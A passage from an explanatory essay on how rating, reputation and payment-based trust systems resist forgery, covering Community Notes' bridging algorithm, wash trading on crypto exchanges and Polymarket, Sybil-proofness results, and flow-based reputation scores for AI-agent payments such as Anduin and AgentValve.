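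To limit the total damage from 1,000 fake accounts to one unit, the operator starts each newcomer with an allowance of 0.001. If every useful rating doubled that allowance, an honest rater would need about ten useful ratings to reach an allowance of 1, or about 20 if the operator were protecting against a million fake accounts. In general, the information that the algorithm discards from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same guarantee must lose information at this rate in the worst case.

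The 21 accounts that forged reviews of the shop would have almost no influence under this system if they were new. Honest customers who post one review a year would also have almost none, so the method suits films, which fans rate often, better than plumbers, whom people review only occasionally. The user must also rate things herself, because her ratings are used to determine which reviewers were right.

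The guarantee limits errors in predictions, not the forger's profit. He could gain influence by rating many popular films accurately, which helps the user, and then use that influence to promote his own film. The total damage would stay within the limit, but that one misleading recommendation might be worth a lot to him. The guarantee also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker who understands the system might post ratings that distort later predictions, a problem Resnick and Sami left for future work.

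### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, asks volunteers to write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers to rate them. It doesn't publish a note just because many people like it. The note also needs support from raters who tend to disagree about other notes. Meta uses the same core method. It models each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum:

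predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and their product is large when they match. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone, and the viewpoints usually reflect politics. X's basic rule is to publish a note if iₙ is above 0.40 and fₙ is not too extreme.

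The estimation penalises large values five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so it attributes one-sided support mainly to shared opinions. If all raters had average leniency and a viewpoint of either −0.5 or +0.5, the published settings would give roughly the following scores.

| Ratings | Note's helpfulness score |
|---|---|
| Both sides rate it helpful | 0.72 |
| One side rates it helpful, the other unhelpful | 0.29 |
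| One side rates it helpful, nobody else rates it | 0.35 |

Only the first note passes. More support from the same side would not raise the third above 0.40, so simply adding votes doesn't work.

Forgers can fake a rater's viewpoint because the system estimates it from past ratings, which they can also supply. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used X's real data up to January 2025 to simulate an attacker whose accounts appear to hold opposing views and then agree on one note. Fewer than ten extra ratings would have pushed as many as 10.7 percent of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. None of the notes that had scored low enough to count as unhelpful could be pushed over it with so few. An "unhelpful" rating could sometimes raise a note's score by changing the estimate of the note's viewpoint.

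Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten accounts' phone plans at $3 a month each. For these accounts, X accepts only phone numbers from trusted carriers, which may rule out the ten-cent verification codes that forgers can buy for ordinary X accounts.

These figures apply to the core formula without X's other safeguards. For example, X also searches for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which should make it harder to reuse the ten accounts. In response to the findings, X added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings it had asked contributors for. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't publish the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1 percent of contributors, he would need 100 times as many accounts, or about $3,000 per note. That estimate comes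 from a cost model, not from attacks on the live site. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X's owner.

An attacker may also want to keep an accurate note from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated raters. When about 20 percent of them marked down every helpful note from one side, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. With politically divided raters, or raters who mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5 percent could block nine-tenths of the notes they targeted.

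The algorithm filters out raters who disagree too often with its final verdicts. In the simulation, this filter worked until about 12 percent of raters were marking down helpful notes from both sides. At that point, those raters had shifted the verdicts so much that their ratings no longer seemed to disagree with the verdicts.

The data that Truong and colleagues used included about 1.15 million raters on X, so 5 percent would be about 58,000 accounts. Buying that many would be expensive, although an attacker who targeted only a few notes would presumably need far fewer. Real volunteers who mark down accurate notes because they dislike the conclusion could do the same damage.

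Requiring agreement also keeps many helpful notes from appearing. The simulated system left at least 30 percent of them unpublished, even without bad raters or political division.

### A limit on the attacker's share

All these methods assume a limit on how much of the data, or of the total influence, one attacker controls. The 20% trimmed mean loses its guarantee once more than a fifth of the records are false, and LIBOR's formula lost its guarantee if five of the 16 banks submitted false rates. The influence limiter works only if the number of fake accounts is capped, and Community Notes works only if most of the apparent agreement comes from real people.

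Any useful formula for combining records has to assume a limit on the number of forgeries. Resnick and Sami proved that a recommender system that is safe against an unlimited number of fake accounts must discard all the information from honest raters. Something other than the formula has to enforce the limit, such as a check that each account belongs to a different person.

A limit of one fifth still leaves small shops exposed. It takes only three forgeries to exceed it at a shop with ten honest reviews, compared with 251 at a shop with 1,000.

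Even a strict limit on identities can fail if participants collude. The 16 banks on the LIBOR panel were all real and well known, but traders at different banks could agree on what to submit, and the formula counted their estimates as independent.

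## Do inputs that cost something to produce resist forgery?

Robust formulas need a limit on how many records a forger can supply, and charging for each record can set that limit. A costly signal is a record that costs more to produce falsely than truthfully. Some expensive records don't meet this definition, because the forger gets the money back.

### Costly for whom?

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how a cost can make a signal believable. Suppose employers can't see who is able, so they pay $20,000 more to anyone with a degree. If the degree costs an able student $10,000 in fees and effort and a less able one $30,000, only the able student will get it. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing. If it cost both students $10,000, both would get it and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

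A signal generally separates honest senders from dishonest ones if it costs honest senders less than they gain from it and costs dishonest senders more than they gain. If both groups would gain the same amount, the signal can separate them only if it costs dishonest senders more.

A simple posting fee can deter honest reviewers more than forgers. An honest customer earns nothing from her review, so a $1 fee may be enough to stop her, while a seller who makes $20 from each fake will pay it. Requiring reviewers to buy the product works better. Someone who already wanted a lamp spends only a little time reviewing it, while a forger attacking a rival's lamp has to buy one he didn't want.

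The cost also has to grow with the distortion. If a $50 account can post any number of ratings, extra fake ratings are free. The forger must also lose the money, unlike the Amazon sellers who refund their recruits and get most of the price back.

### Trading with oneself

Trading volume is cheaper to fake than it looks, because a trader with two accounts can inflate it by passing the same money back and forth. The owner of two AI agents can do the same. This is called wash trading, and US law prohibits it on regulated markets. A million dollars of fake volume costs $3,000 if the fee is 0.3 percent per trade, and nothing if there is no fee.

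*Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) searched two exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta, for sets of trades that left every participant's holdings almost unchanged. Both exchanges have public records that show which account made each trade. The trades it found came to $159 million, and the traders would have paid about $478,000 in fees on them. They made up 4 percent of the trades on IDEX and 1.3 percent on EtherDelta.

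An exchange may fake its own trading volume to climb the rankings that traders consult, and it pays the fees on those trades to itself. Most centralised exchanges don't publish who traded, so *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) looked for unusual patterns in trade sizes. People favour round numbers, for example, and the first digits of genuine trade sizes tend to follow a known distribution. The study compared unregulated exchanges with regulated ones and estimated that 77.5 percent of the volume reported by the unregulated ones was fake. The average among them was over 70 percent, or about 61 percent after adjusting for differences between exchanges. These estimates are indirect, and if customers of unregulated exchanges trade differently for innocent reasons, some of the volume counted as fake is genuine.

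The estimates also vary widely between markets. For digital collectibles, *NFT Bubbles* (2023) reports wash-trading shares of 98 percent on the marketplace LooksRare, 85 percent on X2Y2 and about 2 percent on OpenSea. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked records from the defunct bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, where accounts trading with themselves made up 1.4 percent of volume between 2011 and 2013.

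### Ninety-two thousand dollars of volume for 48 cents

Sirolly and colleagues studied Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At the time, Polymarket charged users no trading fees and didn't verify their identities. Many users expected it to reward past activity with a new cryptocurrency, and its home page ranked markets by trading volume over the previous day. Fake trades could therefore bring a reward at almost no cost.

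In one market, someone bought 95 shares for about $94 and passed them through a chain of 985 trades among 16 accounts. A day later, the last account sold them for half a cent less per share. Calculated from the published trades, the recorded volume was about $92,000 and the loss was 48 cents, excluding blockchain fees.

To find such clusters, Sirolly and colleagues first give each account a score x⁰, the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position, meaning that it got rid of almost everything it had built up. Honest market makers, who earn a living by buying from some traders and selling to others, also close their positions. The method therefore takes account of whom each account trades with:

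xᵢ = ½(xᵢ⁰ + Σ bᵢⱼxⱼ)

Here bᵢⱼ is the share of account i's trading that was with account j. Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other both score 1. If a market maker always closes her positions, but her customers all trade only with her and hold their shares to the end, she scores ⅔ and they score ⅓. The program flags a trade if both accounts score above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off for each market between 0.80 and 0.99 so that the flagged accounts trade as little as possible with everyone else.

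It flagged 24 percent of all the shares traded on Polymarket between November 2022 and October 2025. The proportion peaked near 60 percent in one week of December 2024, stayed below 5 percent in the summer of 2025 and rose to about 20 percent that October. Over the whole period, it was highest in sports markets, at 45 percent, compared with 17 percent in election markets and 3 percent in cryptocurrency markets.

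Other researchers report much lower figures for the same platform. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the method to a selection of markets, while *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) and *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) used narrower definitions.

| Study | What counts as a wash trade | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Trades within nearly closed clusters | 24% of all shares traded |
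| *Whether Is Not When* | The same, in selected markets | 13.8% of shares traded |
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | Trades with oneself and quick reversals between two accounts | 0.97% in the median market |
| *Polymarket-v1 Database* | Closed loops of up to five steps | Close to zero in the markets compared |

The studies cover different markets and periods, but their definitions probably explain much of the gap between their figures. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* presents its figure as a lower bound, and nobody has checked the loop method against confirmed cases. A chain of 985 trades would escape both methods. Even Sirolly and colleagues' broader method misses some schemes. One account traded 6.7 million shares with a changing set of partners, but the program didn't flag it because it always held at least 3,000 shares and so never closed its position.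 The low figures for the summer of 2025 could therefore mean that wash traders had stopped or that they had learned to avoid detection.

False alarms are possible too, since nobody knows for certain which trades were fake. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers stress that their figures are estimates. They also chose two of the program's settings because these worked well on markets with obvious clusters.

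The 24 percent is measured in shares, not dollars, and shares in unlikely events cost very little. The market for one candidate in Romania's 2024 presidential election was the fifth largest by shares, but its 326.5 million shares traded for only $2.6 million in total. The program flagged 98.5 percent of those shares.

Polymarket has since introduced fees. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives the fee in politics markets as 0.04 × p(1 − p) per share, where p is the price. Only the trader who accepts an existing offer pays it. Faking a million shares of volume now costs $10,000 in fees at a price of 50 cents a share, but about $59 at $0.00147, the average price in most of the Romanian trades. In February 2026, Polymarket also began paying rebates to the traders who post the offers, so someone who controls both sides of a trade may get part of the fee back.

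### Why one score for everyone can't be Sybil-proof

A reputation system can try to count only payments to accounts the forger doesn't control, but that requires identifying his accounts. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a score based only on the pattern of links between accounts, and not on who owns them, can't be Sybil-proof unless it rates everyone the same.

The proof works by copying the network. Suppose ten agents have rated one another, and Alba has the highest score. A forger creates ten new accounts and copies every rating in the network among them. Because the copy has the same pattern as the original, the formula must give the false Alba the same score as the real one, so the forger now controls an account tied for first place. ERC-8004's plain average is open to this attack.

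A score computed from one party's own links can resist forgery by a copied network. If a buyer counts only recommendations that lead back to people she has dealt with, the copied network gets no score because she has no links to it. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such scores are Sybil-proof. TrustRank similarly starts from vetted websites, but these scores start from each buyer's own contacts, so an agent no longer has a single public reputation.

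### Following the money from a known provider

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a score of this kind from payments that AI agents had already made through the x402 payment system. The score ranks only providers that the buyer can reach by a three-step route.

Suppose Ana's agent has paid a translation service. Ben's agent has paid the same service and a weather service that Ana has never used. The route runs from Ana to the translator, then to Ben, then to the weather service. Ben's choice counts as evidence for Ana because they share a provider.

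Suppose a forger runs a rival weather service and a thousand fake buyers. When the fake buyers pay his service, he keeps the money and loses only the network fees, which average about 1.7 cents per payment. But these payments don't create a route from Ana, and he can't forge a payment from her however much he spends. To create a route, a fake buyer also has to pay the translator, and the forger doesn't get that money back.

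The score treats each payment total as a pipe whose capacity is the number of dollars paid, and measures the most that could flow from Ana to the candidate at once. Suppose Ana has paid the translator $4, Ben has paid $8 each to the translator and the honest weather service, and a third customer, Cara, has paid $1 to each. The maximum flow from Ana to the weather service is $4, because all of it has to pass through her $4 pipe to the translator.

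This strict version gives many candidates the same score, and 78 percent of the buyers in the test had such ties. Ramji and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions. The first gives Ben and Cara each a copy of Ana's pipe, so the weather service scores 4 + 1 = $5. The second lets them share the two copies, so Ben can use all $8 and the service scores $8. Ramji and colleagues prefer this pooled version.

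All three versions have the same limit, because a flow can't exceed the total capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would cut off the destination. Every route to the forger's service runs through his fake buyers' payments to providers that Ana knows. If those payments total m dollars, his score can be at most m, however many accounts he opens. For a score of $8, he must pay at least $8 to providers he doesn't control.

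### What first place costs

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They used 90 days of data to rank providers for each buyer, then checked which new provider the buyer paid first in the following 30 days. They also added a hypothetical service run by a forger and calculated the least the forger would have to spend to reach a given rank.

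The table compares the pooled version with two simpler methods. The first, customer counts, ranks providers by their total number of buyers. The second, collaborative filtering, counts only buyers who share a provider with the person choosing.

| Method | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 test buyers | Cost of a place in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer counts | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
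| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Anduin, pooled version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

Forging first place costs the equivalent of 20 percent of the test buyers' total spending of $41,331 under Anduin, and 0.9 percent under collaborative filtering. Anduin's advantage over collaborative filtering is therefore its resistance to forgery, not its accuracy. Ranking by customer count makes first place expensive to forge because the leading provider has so many customers, but a place in the top ten costs only $848.

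Ramji and colleagues' headline accuracy figure, 23.6 percent, comes from a variant that uses the logarithm of each payment total, while the 20 percent comes from a different variant that uses dollars plus fees. The logarithmic variant is probably cheaper to attack, because it shrinks large payments much more than small ones. Under its formula, 18 fake buyers who each pay a known provider 30 cents count for slightly more than one honest customer who paid $100. The attack costs about $6, including fees.

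The most valuable buyer is also cheap to capture. That buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on its list cost $291, or 2.3 percent of that amount. Even these costs may be overstated, since the forger's payments to honest providers buy real services, and he recovers part of the money if he can use or resell them.

The limit on forgery also holds only if the forger owns none of the providers the buyer already knows. Suppose Ana has paid $1 to a service that the forger secretly runs. In both looser versions, each fake customer he adds can raise his other service's score by up to $1, at a cost of two network fees, or about 3.4 cents. In the strict version, the whole attack adds at most $1. With a median payment of one cent, a forger could become a known provider to many buyers by selling something cheap and useful, but each buyer would have to spend more than a few cents before the attack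 became profitable.

The test covered few buyers. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and 813 of those started with a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. Predicting a purchase also doesn't show that the provider was any good. All the attackers were simulated, so the results don't show what real forgers would try. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used in most x402 payments, so their employer benefits if agents trust this market.

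### Limiting the loss instead of the ranking

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to decide whether a payment may go through. Each link's capacity is the amount that one agent trusts another with. A $5 payment needs one or more paths with $5 of unused capacity in total, which the system reserves until the buyer reports how the purchase went. If the buyer praises the purchase, the system releases the reserved capacity and adds $5 of direct trust in the seller. If the buyer complains, the system destroys the reserved capacity.

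If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a forger's accounts, those accounts can put at most $20 of honest buyers' money at risk at any moment. Links among the forger's own accounts don't change this limit. Zhang and colleagues proved this and confirmed it in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

A newcomer can buy initial trust from designated honest agents by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust received. Someone who pays $5 to enter can then cheat buyers of only $5, so they gain nothing. This limits how much a seller can steal at any one time, but not in total, because the seller can earn more trust through honest work and then cheat. If a defrauded buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, the system also restores the seller's trust capacity, which the seller can use again.

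Forgers can also attack as buyers by paying honest sellers and then filing false complaints, which destroys trust between honest agents. With paths of up to ten links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most $9 of trust. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish a minimum cost, because a refund returns the money without removing the trust the payment created. Wash traders and refunded reviewers exploit the same weakness.

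AgentValve is also expensive for honest users. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median x402 payment is one cent. AgentValve approved only half of 100 sample payments on a sparse network built from real Ethereum transactions, even at the most permissive settings tested. It approved almost all of them on denser artificial networks, so the protection may become practical only once a market has grown.

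### Who gets priced out?

A fee high enough to stop forgers can also exclude honest people with little money, and a fee that the poorest user can afford won't stop a rich forger. A refundable deposit would be easier on poor users, but the operator would have to work out who deserves a refund, which again requires detecting fakes.

Anduin largely avoids this problem because it uses payments that people make anyway. But in the dollar-based versions, customers who spend more have more influence on other buyers' rankings. Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a customer paid a provider, and this predicted the next provider best, at 25.5 percent. Counting days gives small customers more weight and seems to make forgers wait. In the looser versions, though, a forger could probably avoid most of the wait by paying from 30 accounts on one day instead of from one account on 30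 days.

The objection that costly signals favour established firms is harder to answer. A new provider has no score in Anduin until it wins a customer who shares a provider with somebody else, and a new buyer gets no rankings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a vetted list, which gives whoever writes the list control over those buyers' first choices. AgentValve lets an unknown seller enter by paying a fee, but a seller with savings can buy more trust than one without.

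Costs also deter only forgers who expect to gain less than they spend. The benchmarks that replaced LIBOR are based on real loans, but a bank with billions of dollars in contracts tied to a rate could still profit from a few deliberately bad trades. In Anduin's test, a forger who delivered nothing and captured a quarter of the buyers' future spending would recover the 20 percent that first place had cost him. A forger who wanted to steal data or plant malware might gain far more from a single sale than the cent he charged, and a limit based on the buyer's payments doesn't reflect that gain.
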